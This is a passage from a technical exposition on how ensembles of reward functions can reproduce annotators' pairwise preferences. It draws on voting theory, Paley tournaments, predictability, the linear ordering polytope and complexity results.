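For the 23-response pattern, they listed the 3,414,729 ways in which five voters could rank six chosen responses, and used symmetry to reduce these to 343,896 cases. For each case, the solver CaDiCaL produced a step-by-step proof that the remaining responses can't be added. A second program, which shares no code with the solver, checked every step. Another machine-checked proof shows that the original list covers every possibility. The computation took just under 22 hours on eleven processor cores.

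People still have to check two short arguments. The first is that the order of the voters doesn't matter, so a program can sort them. The second is that, because of the symmetry, we can assume some voter's top two responses are one of two particular pairs. One of the certified 22-response patterns has no symmetry, so its proof needs only the sorting argument. That certificate alone is enough to show that N(5) is at most 22.

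Anyone can check a particular success by counting votes in the five rankings. But the lower bound of 13 relies on the search having covered every extension of every 11-response pattern, which the certificates don't prove.

### Shortlists stay short when voters are few

Counting arguments show that any fixed number of voters will fail to reproduce some patterns once there are enough responses, but they don't identify which features of a pattern the voters can't reproduce. One such feature is the size of the pattern's smallest dominating set. A dominating set is a shortlist of responses such that every response not on it loses to at least one that is.

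In the seven-response Paley tournament, the shortlist 0, 2, 3 works. Response 0 beats 1, 2 and 4, response 2 beats 6, and response 3 beats 5. No shortlist of two works, because any two responses both lose to some third one. Responses 0 and 1, for example, both lose to 6.

Alon and colleagues proved that if three voters produced the pattern, then however many responses it has, a shortlist of three is enough to ensure that every other response loses to at least one on the list. Some such limit exists for any fixed number of voters, k. One of their proofs treats a response's positions in the k rankings as the coordinates of a point in k-dimensional space. A theorem in geometry then guarantees a shortlist, whose size depends only on k, such that every response z not on it lies between the same two shortlisted responses, x and y, in every ranking. Each ranking therefore places either x or y above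 z. Since k is odd, one of the two is above z in a majority of the rankings, and z loses to it.

The best known limit on the size of the smallest dominating set is 12 responses for five voters and 44 for seven, according to results Bachmeier and colleagues quote from a 2011 work by Fidler. Patterns in general have no such limit. Milans, Schreiber and West (2011) point out in *Acyclic sets in k-majority tournaments* that the smallest dominating set can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of responses. Some patterns therefore need a dominating set of 13 responses, and five voters can't produce those patterns.

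This happens only at very large sizes, so dominating sets explain why a limit exists but are a poor guide to where it is. A Paley tournament is certain to need more than x responses on its shortlist if it has more than x² × 2^(2x−2) responses in all. For x = 12, that is 603,979,776 responses, and until 2026 the smallest specific pattern known to need more than five voters was about that large.

Milans and colleagues found another sign that a pattern came from a small number of voters, and it appears with fewer responses. If three voters produced a pattern on m responses, it must contain a cycle-free group of at least √m responses. By a classical theorem, any two rankings of m responses either agree on the order of some √m of them or put some √m of them in exactly opposite orders. If the first two voters agree on the group's order, they form a majority and their order prevails. If they rank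 it in opposite orders, they cancel out and the third voter's order prevails. In both cases the majority follows a single ranking of the group, so the group contains no cycle.

With 10,000 responses, three voters always leave a cycle-free group of at least 100. In almost every pattern on 10,000 responses, the largest such group has at most 27. For five voters, the guaranteed size is the fourth root of the number of responses, or 10 in this case, so this test reveals their limits only when there are many more responses.

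### Typical patterns need fewer

The hard patterns above came from deliberate construction and long searches. To see what is typical, Bachmeier and colleagues generated patterns at random and computed the smallest number of voters needed for each. They used several methods, four of which appear below.

The first method decides each pair by a coin toss. The other three generate 51 voters and take the majority preference on each pair. In one, each voter has a completely random ranking. In another, the voters' rankings scatter around a reference ranking, and a ranking becomes 5% less likely with each pair on which it differs from the reference. In the last, voters and alternatives have random positions on a two-dimensional map, and each voter prefers the closer of two alternatives. The figures are averages over 30 patterns.

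| Alternatives | Coin tosses | Random rankings | Scatter around a shared ranking | Two-dimensional map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 11 | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.87 | 2.33 |
| 15 | 5.00 | 3.27 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| 21 | 5.00 | 4.47 | 3.00 | 2.87 |

No pattern needed more than five voters, even though 51 voters produced most of them. Patterns needed fewer voters when the opinions behind them had more structure. With 21 alternatives, every coin-toss pattern needed five voters, while patterns from voters on a map hardly ever needed more than three. The map is perhaps the closest of the four to annotators who weigh a few qualities of a response differently, such as length and accuracy, although real tastes may have more than two dimensions.

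The experiments stop at 21 alternatives. Not far beyond that size, five voters can no longer produce most coin-toss patterns. A counting argument in the companion paper by Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan considers patterns on 39 alternatives in which each alternative wins exactly half of its contests, and shows that five voters can produce fewer than one in 28,000 of them.

Real preferences look more like the structured models, since almost all tie-free patterns in PrefLib need three voters or fewer. One reason may be that many of these patterns break up into blocks. A block is a group of responses such that each response outside it either beats the whole group or loses to the whole group. Bachmeier and colleagues prove that the number of voters a pattern needs is the largest number needed within any one block or for the contests between blocks.

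Blocks could greatly reduce the number of reward functions needed for machine-written text, where many responses to a prompt are near-copies of each other. Suppose 100 responses fall into ten blocks of ten. The contests within each block form a pattern on ten responses, and so do the contests between blocks if each block is treated as one response. Five voters can produce any pattern on ten responses, so five reward functions are enough for all 100, whereas the worst pattern on 100 responses requires at least 11. Real near-copies would rarely form perfect blocks, because annotators' choices are noisy and a few verdicts will differ between copies.

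Ties increase the number of reward functions needed, because reproducing a tie requires exactly half of the voters on each side, which is stricter than requiring a majority. PrefLib also contained 185 patterns with at least one tie. Bachmeier and colleagues were able to analyse 85 of them, none with more than 40 alternatives, and these needed up to eight voters. Annotator data will have many ties if an even number of people judge each pair. An ensemble that can break those ties either way doesn't need the extra reward functions, and five are again enough for prompts with up to 12 responses.

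## Reproducing how strong each majority is

An ensemble can pick every winner correctly and still misrepresent how divided people are. With 100 responses, McGarvey's recipe might represent a 90% majority by 4,951 votes out of 9,900, barely more than half. How much larger the majorities can be depends on the pattern of pairwise winners. Voting theorists measure this with predictability, the largest vote share that every majority in the pattern can reach at once.

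### A guessing game

Predictability is the best that an ensemble of any size, with any weights, can do on its weakest majority. Shepardson and Tovey, who introduced the idea, compute it from a two-player game. Alice picks a pair of responses and Bob simultaneously picks a ranking. Bob wins if his ranking agrees with the majority on Alice's pair.

Both players may choose at random, with any probabilities. Bob's probabilities are then the weights of an ensemble, and his chance of winning on a given pair is the ensemble's share for that pair's winner. Predictability is the highest chance of winning he can guarantee, whichever pair Alice picks. Alice can choose her probabilities to limit his chance of winning, and by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lowest limit she can set equals the highest chance he can guarantee.

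In the three-annotator cycle, suppose Alice picks each pair with probability 1/3. Bob then wins at most 2/3 of the time, because a ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts. If Bob picks each annotator's ranking with probability 1/3, he wins 2/3 of the time whichever pair Alice picks. The predictability of the cycle is therefore 2/3.

The same ceiling of 2/3 applies to every tie-free pattern that contains a cycle. Suppose the shortest cycle had four or more responses and began with a over b and b over c. If c beats a, the three form a shorter cycle, and if a beats c, leaving out b gives one. So the shortest cycle has three responses, and Alice can limit herself to its three pairs. Without a cycle, one ranking gets every verdict right and predictability is 1, so no tie-free pattern has a predictability between 2/3 and 1.

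If each annotator ranks the responses consistently, the three winning shares in a cycle of three responses can add up to at most 2. So if every majority on a prompt is larger than two thirds, there are no cycles, and a single reward function reproduces all the verdicts. We can't tell how often this happens from the average majorities in the datasets that Halpern and colleagues compiled, because a cycle can include a lopsided pair, as with winning shares of 90%, 55% and 52%.

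Larger patterns can have lower predictability. In 1990, Gilboa found a pattern on 54 responses with a predictability below 2/3, and Shepardson and Tovey later showed that the smallest such pattern has eight responses. This eight-response pattern is the one that three voters can't produce. No ranking agrees with more than 13 of a particular set of 20 verdicts in it. Alice picks each of those 20 with equal probability, which limits Bob to 13/20, or 65%.

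The symmetry of a Paley tournament makes all pairs interchangeable, so Alice can do no better than to pick one uniformly at random. Predictability is then the largest number of verdicts that one ranking can match, divided by the number of pairs. On 23 responses that is 161/253, or 7/11. Bob can reach this value by applying each of the tournament's 253 symmetries to a ranking that matches 161 verdicts and picking one of the results at random. An ensemble of these 253 rankings splits 161 to 92 on every pair.

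### Majorities shrink as responses are added

Alon proved that every pattern on m responses has a predictability of at least 1/2 + 1/(16√m). For 100 responses, this guarantees majorities of at least 50.6%.

The proof shows that however Alice distributes her probabilities, Bob has a ranking that wins slightly more than half the time. In the simplest case, coin tosses decide the verdicts and all pairs count equally. Bob sets aside half of the responses as a reference group. Each remaining response has m/2 contests against this group, and its numbers of wins and losses typically differ by about √m. Bob ranks the responses with more wins above the group and those with more losses below it. Each of these m/2 responses then contributes a surplus of about √m correct verdicts, for a total of order m√m. There are about m²/2 pairs, so the advantage over a random ranking is of order 1/√m.

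A pattern can give every response equal numbers of wins and losses against the reference group. Alon therefore splits the group again at random, because a response balanced against the whole group is usually unbalanced against a random part of it.

Nothing better than order 1/√m is possible in general. Alon uses de la Vega's theorem that, for almost every pattern, every ranking agrees with at most half of the verdicts plus a constant times m√m. Dividing by the number of pairs shows that the predictability of almost every pattern exceeds 1/2 by at most a constant times 1/√m. With enough responses, most patterns therefore permit only narrow majorities, however large the ensemble.

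Bob's best strategy may mix an enormous number of rankings. Alon shows that a random sample of about 1,024 × m ln m of them can keep at least half of the guaranteed lead, so that every winner gets at least 1/2 + 1/(32√m) of the votes. With 100 responses, this takes roughly 472,000 rankings and guarantees majorities of about 50.3%. Fiol's method guarantees more with only 95 voters, because a majority of 95 is at least 48 votes, or 50.5%. Alon's sample gives the stronger guarantee only when there are more responses. At 10,000 responses, it guarantees 50.03%, compared with 50.005% for Fiol's method.

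The constants are also loose, because Alon did not try to optimise them. The formula guarantees just under 51% for 43 responses, but the Paley tournament of that size, one of the hardest patterns known, allows 60.1%.

Annotators rarely compare every pair of responses. If they compare each response with at most d others, √d replaces √m in Alon's bound, with a different constant. The guaranteed lead then doesn't shrink as the number of responses grows.

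Large majorities also reduce the number of reward functions needed to pick the winners. If every winner among m responses has a share of at least 1/2 + δ, then by Alon's sampling argument some set of about (ln m)/δ² equally weighted rankings picks every winner correctly. When every majority is at least 60%, that is 461 rankings for 100 responses and 922 for 10,000. The first figure is higher than the 95 required by Fiol's method, but the second is far below the 9,987 it requires.

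### High predictability doesn't guarantee a small ensemble

If k voters reproduce a tie-free pattern and k is odd, each winner gets at least (k+1)/2 of the k votes. The pattern's predictability must therefore be at least (k+1)/(2k), which is 2/3 for three voters, 3/5 for five and 4/7 for seven. (This assumes equal votes.)

Shepardson and Tovey asked in 2009 whether the converse holds, meaning that any pattern with a predictability of at least (k+1)/(2k) can come from k voters. There was reason to doubt this, because predictability allows any number of rankings with any weights, while k voters supply only k rankings, each with weight 1/k. But when k is three, the two conditions agree on every pattern with up to nine responses.

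In 2026 Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed that the converse is false. They checked all 9,733,056 distinct patterns on ten responses and found 1,013 that have a predictability of 2/3 but can't come from three voters. Five voters can produce each of them. Of these patterns, 1,009 have no symmetry.

A more regular example has 11 responses, numbered from 0 to 10 around a circle, each of which beats the ones 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 places further round. Six rankings give every winner exactly four votes out of six:

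- 10-0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8-9
- 4-5-6-7-8-9-10-0-1-2-3
- 7-9-0-2-4-6-8-10-1-3-5
- 8-10-1-3-5-7-9-0-2-4-6
- 2-5-8-0-3-6-9-1-4-7-10
- 3-6-9-1-4-7-10-2-5-8-0

For instance, response 0 beats response 1, and the first, second, third and fifth rankings agree. No ensemble can do better than two thirds on every pair, because the pattern contains cycles. Removing any one ranking leaves five that pick every winner, some by four to one and others by three to two. No three rankings give every winner at least two of three votes, which would also reach two thirds. Another pattern on 11 responses needs nine voters to reach two thirds on every pair, though five are enough to pick its winners.

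With three voters, the converse fails only when predictability is exactly 2/3, because no pattern with a cycle can exceed that. With five voters, it also fails above the threshold of 3/5. Five voters can't produce the Paley tournament on 43 responses, even though its predictability is 181/301, slightly above 3/5. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan also ruled out the Paley tournament on 23 responses for five voters, and its predictability is well above the threshold.

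| Pattern | Predictability | Fewest voters it permits | Fewest voters that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight responses, beyond three voters | 65.0% | 5 | 5 |
| Ten responses, each of the 1,013 | 66.7% | 3 | 5 |
| Paley, 11 responses | 63.6% | 5 | 5 |
| Paley, 23 responses | 63.6% | 5 | At least 7 |
| Paley, 31 responses | 61.3% | 5 | At least 7 |
| Paley, 43 responses | 60.1% | 5 | At least 7 |

The Paley tournaments on 11 and 23 responses have exactly the same predictability, but five voters can produce only the smaller one. So high predictability doesn't prove that a small ensemble exists, though low predictability does rule one out.

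Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan leave open whether the converse holds for seven or more voters. However, Alon's theorem and the counting argument for majority patterns already show that it fails for every odd number of voters above about 2,000. For example, Alon's theorem guarantees that every majority pattern on 140,000 responses has predictability above the threshold for 3,001 voters. If the converse held, 3,001 voters could produce all of these patterns, but the counting argument shows that some require more than 4,400.

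### When narrow majorities are impossible

Some patterns also force an ensemble to make certain majorities larger than necessary. With three voters, each verdict in a three-response cycle must be two to one, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts. A unanimous verdict is possible only on a pair that belongs to no such cycle, but some patterns force a unanimous verdict there.

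When three voters can produce a pattern on up to eight responses, they can do so without being unanimous on any pair. On nine responses, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found 254 patterns that require three voters to be unanimous on some pair. These are 0.15% of the patterns three voters can produce on nine responses, and the proportion rises to 1.3% on ten.

Similarly, five voters can produce the Paley tournament on 19 responses, but a machine-checked proof shows that they can't do so with every verdict at three to two. At least one majority has to be four to one or larger, and getting a margin of exactly 1 on every pair takes at least seven voters. If any single verdict is reversed, five voters can produce the new pattern with every verdict at three to two.

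### Which tables of margins are possible

A group of voters can reproduce a table of pairwise margins exactly only if the margins are all odd or all even. In each pair, the votes for and against a response add up to the number of voters, so the margin is odd when that number is odd and even when it is even. *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées* (Debord, 1987) proves that any table of whole-number margins meeting this condition can come from some group of voters.

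McGarvey's recipe is enough to prove it. Two rankings put a ahead of b by 2 and cancel on every other pair, so using them three times gives a lead of 6. If the margins are all even, the number of voters equals the sum of the margins. If they are all odd, one voter first creates a margin of 1 on every pair. The remaining differences are all even, so the same kind of two-ranking sets can make them up.

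For example, suppose a beats b by 5, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1. The construction starts with one voter who ranks the responses a-b-c. Then a's lead over b has to rise by 4, b's lead over c has to rise by 2, and c has to go from losing to a by 1 to winning by 1. This takes eight more voters, and the nine together have only three different rankings.

| Ranking | Voters | a against b | b against c | c against a |
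|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-b-c | 4 | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| c-a-b | 3 | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| b-c-a | 2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Reproducing these margins takes at least nine voters. The three margins in the cycle sum to 9, and each voter adds at most 1 to that sum, because each agrees with at most two of the verdicts and disagrees with at least one. In general, a three-response cycle requires at least as many voters as the sum of its margins.

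The number of voters needed grows with the margins, but the number of reward functions doesn't, because identical voters can be combined into one reward function with a larger weight. The nine voters here become three reward functions with weights of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. For m responses, the recipe never needs more than m(m−1) + 1 reward functions, which is 9,901 for 100 responses.

Debord's theorem covers so many tables because it doesn't fix the number of voters. Suppose a separate group of three people judges each pair, and the groups unanimously prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. All three margins are 3. Nine voters, three with each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, reproduce these margins exactly, but they split six to three on every pair, so each majority falls from 100% to 67%. When the number of voters is fixed, some combinations of large margins are impossible. Nehring and Pivato, restating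 Alon's result, note that all combinations are possible only when every margin is below a limit of order 1/√m of the votes.

All of Debord's tables remain possible even under a strong restriction on people's tastes. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2021), in *Weighted majority tournaments and Kemeny ranking with 2-dimensional Euclidean preferences*, place voters and responses in a plane and assume that each voter prefers the nearer of two responses. They put all the responses on a circle. The points equally far from a and b form a line through the centre, which meets the circle at two opposite points. They add a voter beside each of these points, slightly on a's side, so both voters prefer a to b. For every other pair of responses, the two voters are on opposite sides of the pair's line, so their preferences cancel out, as McGarvey's two rankings do.

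The construction depends on extremely precise positions. With 100 responses, the two closest are 2^−99 of a radian apart. The construction therefore does not contradict Bachmeier and colleagues' finding that voters placed at random on such a map usually produce patterns that three or fewer voters can reproduce.

Some of the possible tables are also much less likely than others. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, studies very large groups in which each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. More cyclic tables of margins are less likely to arise. With three candidates, two of the eight majority patterns are cycles, but a cycle appears only about 9% of the time. Still, the probability of any tie-free pattern, combined with any order of its majorities from narrowest to widest, does not shrink to zero as the group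 grows.

### Reproducing unanimous agreement

The strongest possible majority is a unanimous one. If everyone prefers a to b and b to c, then everyone prefers a to c, so unanimous preferences can't form a cycle. They form a partial order, which is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs undecided.

Suppose an ensemble of reward functions must agree on exactly the pairs where people are unanimous, so that on every other pair at least one reward function favours each side. The smallest number of reward functions that can do this is the dimension of the partial order formed by the unanimous preferences, which Dushnik and Miller defined in 1941. Dimension ignores how many people hold each view, so a dissenting view counts the same whether one annotator in a hundred holds it or half of them do. If the ensemble only had to respect the agreements and not show the disagreements, one reward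 function would be enough.

Suppose there are four responses, and everyone prefers a to b and c to d but people disagree about the other four pairs. The rankings a-b-c-d and c-d-a-b agree only on those two preferences, so the dimension is 2.

Bachmeier and colleagues restate Dushnik and Miller's test for whether two rankings are enough. The two rankings must disagree on every disputed pair, which is possible only if we can choose a winner for each disputed pair so that the choices are transitive. This means that if one response is chosen over a second and the second over a third, the first is also chosen over the third. In the example, choosing a and b over c and d meets the condition. Adding these choices to the agreed preferences gives a-b-c-d, and adding the opposite choices gives c-d-a-b.

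Two rankings fail for some partial orders on six responses. Suppose everyone prefers a to y and z, b to x and z, and c to x and y, and people disagree about every other pair. Some ranking must then put x above a, some ranking must put y above b, and some ranking must put z above c. No ranking can do two of these at once. If x is above a and y is above b, the agreed preferences for a over y and b over x complete a cycle: x above a, a above y, y above b, and b above x. The ensemble therefore needs at least three rankings, and these three are enough:

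- b-c-x-a-y-z
- a-c-y-b-x-z
- a-b-z-c-x-y

The same construction works with more responses. Suppose there are 50 on each side, and everyone prefers each response on the first side to all but one on the second. Then there are 50 disputed pairs across the two sides, and each needs its own ranking. This is the worst case, because a theorem Hiraguchi published in 1951 shows that the dimension for m responses, with m at least 4, is at most m/2, rounded down. The number of reward functions needed to separate unanimous pairs from disputed ones therefore grows in proportion to m in the worst case, faster than the m/log m needed to reproduce every majority verdict.

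## Reproducing the exact shares

An ensemble matches the shares exactly if, on every pair, the total weight of the members that prefer a response equals the fraction of annotators who prefer it. Every pattern of majority verdicts has an ensemble that produces it, but some tables of shares have no ensemble of any size that matches them exactly.

### The triangle condition

Consider the verdicts a over b, b over c, and c over a. Any ranking agrees with at least one of them and at most two. Each member of an ensemble adds its weight to a share once for every verdict it agrees with, and the weights sum to one, so the three shares must satisfy the triangle condition:

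1 ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2

If 90% of annotators prefer a to b, 90% prefer b to c and 90% prefer c to a, the three shares sum to 2.7, and no ensemble of reward functions can reproduce them.

Some tables cannot be reproduced exactly even though their majorities form no cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example in which 90% choose a over b, 90% choose b over c, and only 60% choose a over c. The ranking a-b-c matches all three majorities, but p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2. In any ensemble that matches the first two shares, at most 10% of the weight puts b above a and at most 10% puts c above b. The rest ranks the responses a-b-c, so the share preferring a to c must be at least 80%, not 60%.

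With three responses, every table that meets the triangle condition has an ensemble that matches it. The three shares are the coordinates of a point in a cube, and at each of its eight corners every share is 0 or 1. Six corners are the possible rankings, and the other two are the cycle a-over-b-over-c-over-a and its reverse. The weighted averages of the six rankings fill the cube except for a pyramid at each cyclic corner. The tables in those pyramids are the ones that fail the triangle condition, and they take up a third of the cube.

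Si applies the condition to an experiment on snacks. Of the participants, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. The sum is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, so an ensemble must exist. This one works:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
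| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

### The linear ordering polytope

The same geometry works for more responses. A table for m responses has m(m−1)/2 shares, one for each pair, so it is a point in a space of that many dimensions. Each ranking is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The weighted averages of these points form a solid with flat sides, called the linear ordering polytope. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, state that a table can come from a mixture of rankings exactly when its point lies in this polytope.

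Each side of the polytope corresponds to one inequality. For up to five responses, the triangle conditions and the requirement that shares lie between 0 and 1 give all the inequalities. With six responses, additional inequalities are needed.

In the six-response example of unanimous agreement from the previous section, everyone prefers a to y and z, b to x and z, and c to x and y. If every other pair splits 50–50, the table meets every triangle condition, but no ensemble can reproduce it. Every member would have to respect the six unanimous preferences, and a ranking that respects them can put x above a, y above b, or z above c, but no more than one of these. The shares p(x,a), p(y,b) and p(z,c) can therefore sum to at most 1, but in the table they sum to 1.5.

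Conditions of this sort multiply quickly. The counts of sides below come from Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*.

| Responses | Sides of the polytope | Sides due to the 0–1 limits and triangle conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 910 | 70 |
| 7 | 87,472 | 112 |
| 8 | At least 488,602,996 | 168 |

A general formula is unlikely to help. Doignon and Saito's *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) cites a 1989 proof by Fishburn and Falmagne that no finite set of simple conditions is sufficient for every number of responses.

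### How many reward functions an exact match takes

For m responses, if any ensemble matches a table, one with at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 members does too. Halpern and colleagues derive this from a theorem Constantin Carathéodory published in 1911. The limit is 4 members for three responses, 11 for five, 29 for eight and 4,951 for 100.

The proof removes members one at a time by shifting weight without changing any share. The five annotators in the first section give an ensemble with a weight of 2/5 on a-b-c and 1/5 each on c-b-a, a-c-b and b-c-a. The rankings a-c-b and b-c-a are the reverse of each other, as are a-b-c and c-b-a, so equal weight on the two rankings in either pair adds equally to both sides of every comparison. Moving 1/5 from a-c-b to a-b-c and 1/5 from b-c-a to c-b-a therefore leaves every share as it was. The result is the two-member ensemble from the first section, with weights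 of 3/5 and 2/5.

In general, a shift must satisfy one equation for each pair, to keep that pair's share fixed, and one more to keep the total weight at one. When an ensemble has more members than there are equations, some nonzero shift satisfies them all. It can continue until one member's weight reaches zero and that member drops out. Repeating this leaves at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 members.

This also improves the earlier bound for margins. Any table of margins that meets Debord's condition comes from some group of voters, and an ensemble that matches the group's shares also matches its margins. For 100 responses, the bound falls from 9,901 reward functions to 4,951.

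Almost every table of shares needs the maximum number of reward functions, which is 29 for eight responses. The weights of k rankings must sum to one, so only k−1 of them can vary freely. Two given rankings therefore produce a line of tables, three produce a triangle, and k produce a shape with at most k−1 dimensions. With 28 rankings, each shape has at most 27 dimensions, and there are only finitely many ways to choose the rankings. These shapes can't fill the 28-dimensional polytope of tables for eight responses, just as a finite number of lines and triangles can't fill a solid. By comparison, five equally weighted reward functions can reproduce any tie-free pattern of majority verdicts on eight responses.

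Exact matching can take several reward functions even if annotators differ only by chance. Suppose a single reward function gives a, b and c scores of 2, 1 and 0, and everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Then 73% prefer a to b, 73% prefer b to c, and 88% prefer a to c. But each member of an ensemble gives its whole weight to the response it scores higher, so an ensemble needs four members to match these shares. They rank the responses a-b-c (with a weight of 58%), a-c-b (15%), b-a-c (15%) and c-b-a (12%).

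The number of annotators also limits how many reward functions are needed, because using one for each annotator's ranking always reproduces the shares exactly. With eight responses, the shares from 20 annotators therefore never require more than 20 reward functions, while those from 1,000 annotators never require more than 29. Tables from small groups are among the exceptions to the "almost every" rule, because with n annotators the shares can only be multiples of 1/n.

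### The same weights on every prompt

Matching the majority verdicts across a dataset takes only as many reward functions as the prompt that needs the most. Matching the exact shares is harder because an ensemble uses the same weights for every prompt.

Suppose two prompts have two responses each, and 60% of annotators prefer the first response on the first prompt and 70% prefer it on the second. Two reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can match the first prompt but can't produce 70% on the second. Three reward functions with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 can match both. The first function favours the first response on both prompts, the second favours it only on the second prompt, and the third favours it on neither.

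The following method works for any dataset in which each prompt's table lies in its own polytope. Each prompt gets a line of length one, divided among the rankings whose weighted mix matches its table, in proportion to their weights. We lay the lines on top of each other and cut all of them wherever any one has a boundary. Each resulting piece becomes a reward function that uses, on each prompt, the ranking in whose segment it falls. A prompt with m responses needs at most m(m−1)/2 boundaries, so the ensemble needs at most one more member than the dataset has pairs. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each, the limit is 6,001. The dimension argument applies here too, so if the shares can take any value, almost every such dataset needs the maximum number of members.

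If each prompt has n annotators, the boundaries can all fall at multiples of 1/n, so n reward functions are enough for any number of prompts. The annotators can differ between prompts, as long as each one ranks all the responses to any prompt they annotate.

If every prompt has only two responses, the number of reward functions needed is much smaller still. Suppose 100 annotators judge each pair. Seven reward functions with weights of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 37% can match every split, because some selection of these weights adds up to any whole percentage from 0 to 100. On a prompt that splits 63 to 37, the 37% function favours one response and the remaining six favour the other. If the data include all 101 possible splits, six functions are too few because they have only 64 combinations.

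These seven functions needn't resemble anybody's views, and they may do no better than chance on new prompts.

### Finding an exact ensemble is hard

Carathéodory's theorem guarantees a fairly small ensemble for any table in the polytope, but finding one can be hard. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. The result holds even for a single prompt with exactly known shares on every pair.

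The proof starts from a problem called minimum feedback arc set, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. Given a list of verdicts such as "a over b", the task is to find a ranking that contradicts as few of them as possible. In the three-annotator cycle, the minimum is one. For long lists, no known algorithm is always fast. Halpern and colleagues show that a fast way to find exact ensembles would supply one:

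1. Such a method would also test quickly whether a table lies in the polytope. Run it on the table, stop it if it exceeds its guaranteed time, and add up the weights of any ensemble it returns. If the shares match, the table is inside. If they don't, or if nothing comes back, it is outside.
2. The average number of listed verdicts that an ensemble's members contradict depends only on the ensemble's shares, and it rises or falls in proportion to them. An average is never lower than its lowest component, so a single ranking attains the lowest value in the entire polytope. That ranking solves the feedback arc set problem.
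3. A theorem by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver converts a fast test of whether points lie inside a shape into a fast method for approximating the lowest value of such a quantity over the shape. The shape must not be too thin in any direction. McGarvey's pairs of rankings, which move one share and leave the rest at 50%, show that the polytope is wide enough.
4. The number of contradicted verdicts is a whole number, so an approximation that is off by less than one half gives the exact answer after rounding.

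The same reasoning explains why the number of sides grows so quickly. Doignon and Rexhep point out that a list of inequalities whose length grew only polynomially with m would also imply that P = NP.

The theorem is about prompts with many responses, which most preference datasets don't have. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, few enough for a standard linear program to find suitable weights. A developer can solve each prompt separately and then combine the results by cutting the lines as above. Larger cases are becoming feasible. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) describes a program that finds the closest point in the polytope for pairwise choices among up to 35 options on one consumer graphics card. An older method can take more than a week at that size.

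### Why observed shares can fall outside the polytope

If the same people judge every pair and each is consistent, their shares lie in the polytope. Shares from real data can fall outside it for three reasons.

Some individuals are inconsistent. A language model acting as a judge, for example, can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of comparisons between long answers, reports such cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Human annotators are inconsistent too. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

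Unsteadiness alone doesn't put a table outside the polytope, however. A person who switches between two consistent rankings contributes a mixture of rankings, just as two people would. Even true cycles often don't show up in the shares. If the other annotators split evenly on all three pairs, the sum in the triangle condition exceeds its limit of 2 only when more than a third of all annotators hold a cycle in the same direction. Cycles in opposite directions cancel out.

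Small samples are a second cause. Suppose a population splits evenly on all three pairs, and a different group of three randomly chosen people judges each pair. The nine votes are like nine coin tosses. The sum falls outside the limits if seven or more votes, or two or fewer, go with the cycle, which happens 18% of the time. For a population like the three annotators in the cycle, whose shares lie exactly on the polytope's boundary, it happens 39% of the time.

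The third cause is that different kinds of people may judge different pairs. If professional cooks compare a with b while beginners compare b with c, the table doesn't describe any single population, and collecting more votes won't fix that. Assigning pairs to people at random prevents this but doesn't remove sampling noise.

### What tests on choice data have found

A test checks whether a table is further outside the polytope than chance would explain. The usual approach is to find the nearest table inside the polytope and compare its distance with the distances that sampling noise could produce. Standard resampling methods can give wrong answers because the polytope has edges and corners, so Si uses a modified method that also works when each person sees a different random selection of pairs. In simulations with 100 people who answered ten questions each, this method wrongly rejected about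 5% of populations with a sum at the limit of 2. It correctly rejected 76% of populations with a sum of 2.12, but only about 15% of those with a sum of 2.03.

Human choices have mostly satisfied the triangle conditions. In the snack experiment, 31 people chose between all pairs of 17 snacks, and Si found that every set of three, four or five snacks met the conditions. Only 4.8% of random tables for five options lie in the polytope, so the conditions are not easy to meet. The participants also didn't share one ranking, since 26% of the sets of five contained majority preferences that no single ranking could explain. But the same people judged every pair, so the result mainly shows that individual inconsistency was too small or too varied to violate the conditions.

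A second dataset is closer to typical annotation data because it records only the share of responses for each option in a pair, not who made each choice. People saw two distorted versions of an image and picked the one more similar to the original, with 40 responses for each comparison. Fewer than 1% of the 174,720 sets of five images fell outside the polytope. Si then used half of the data to find sets that failed and the other half to test them, and the test rejected 66 sets.

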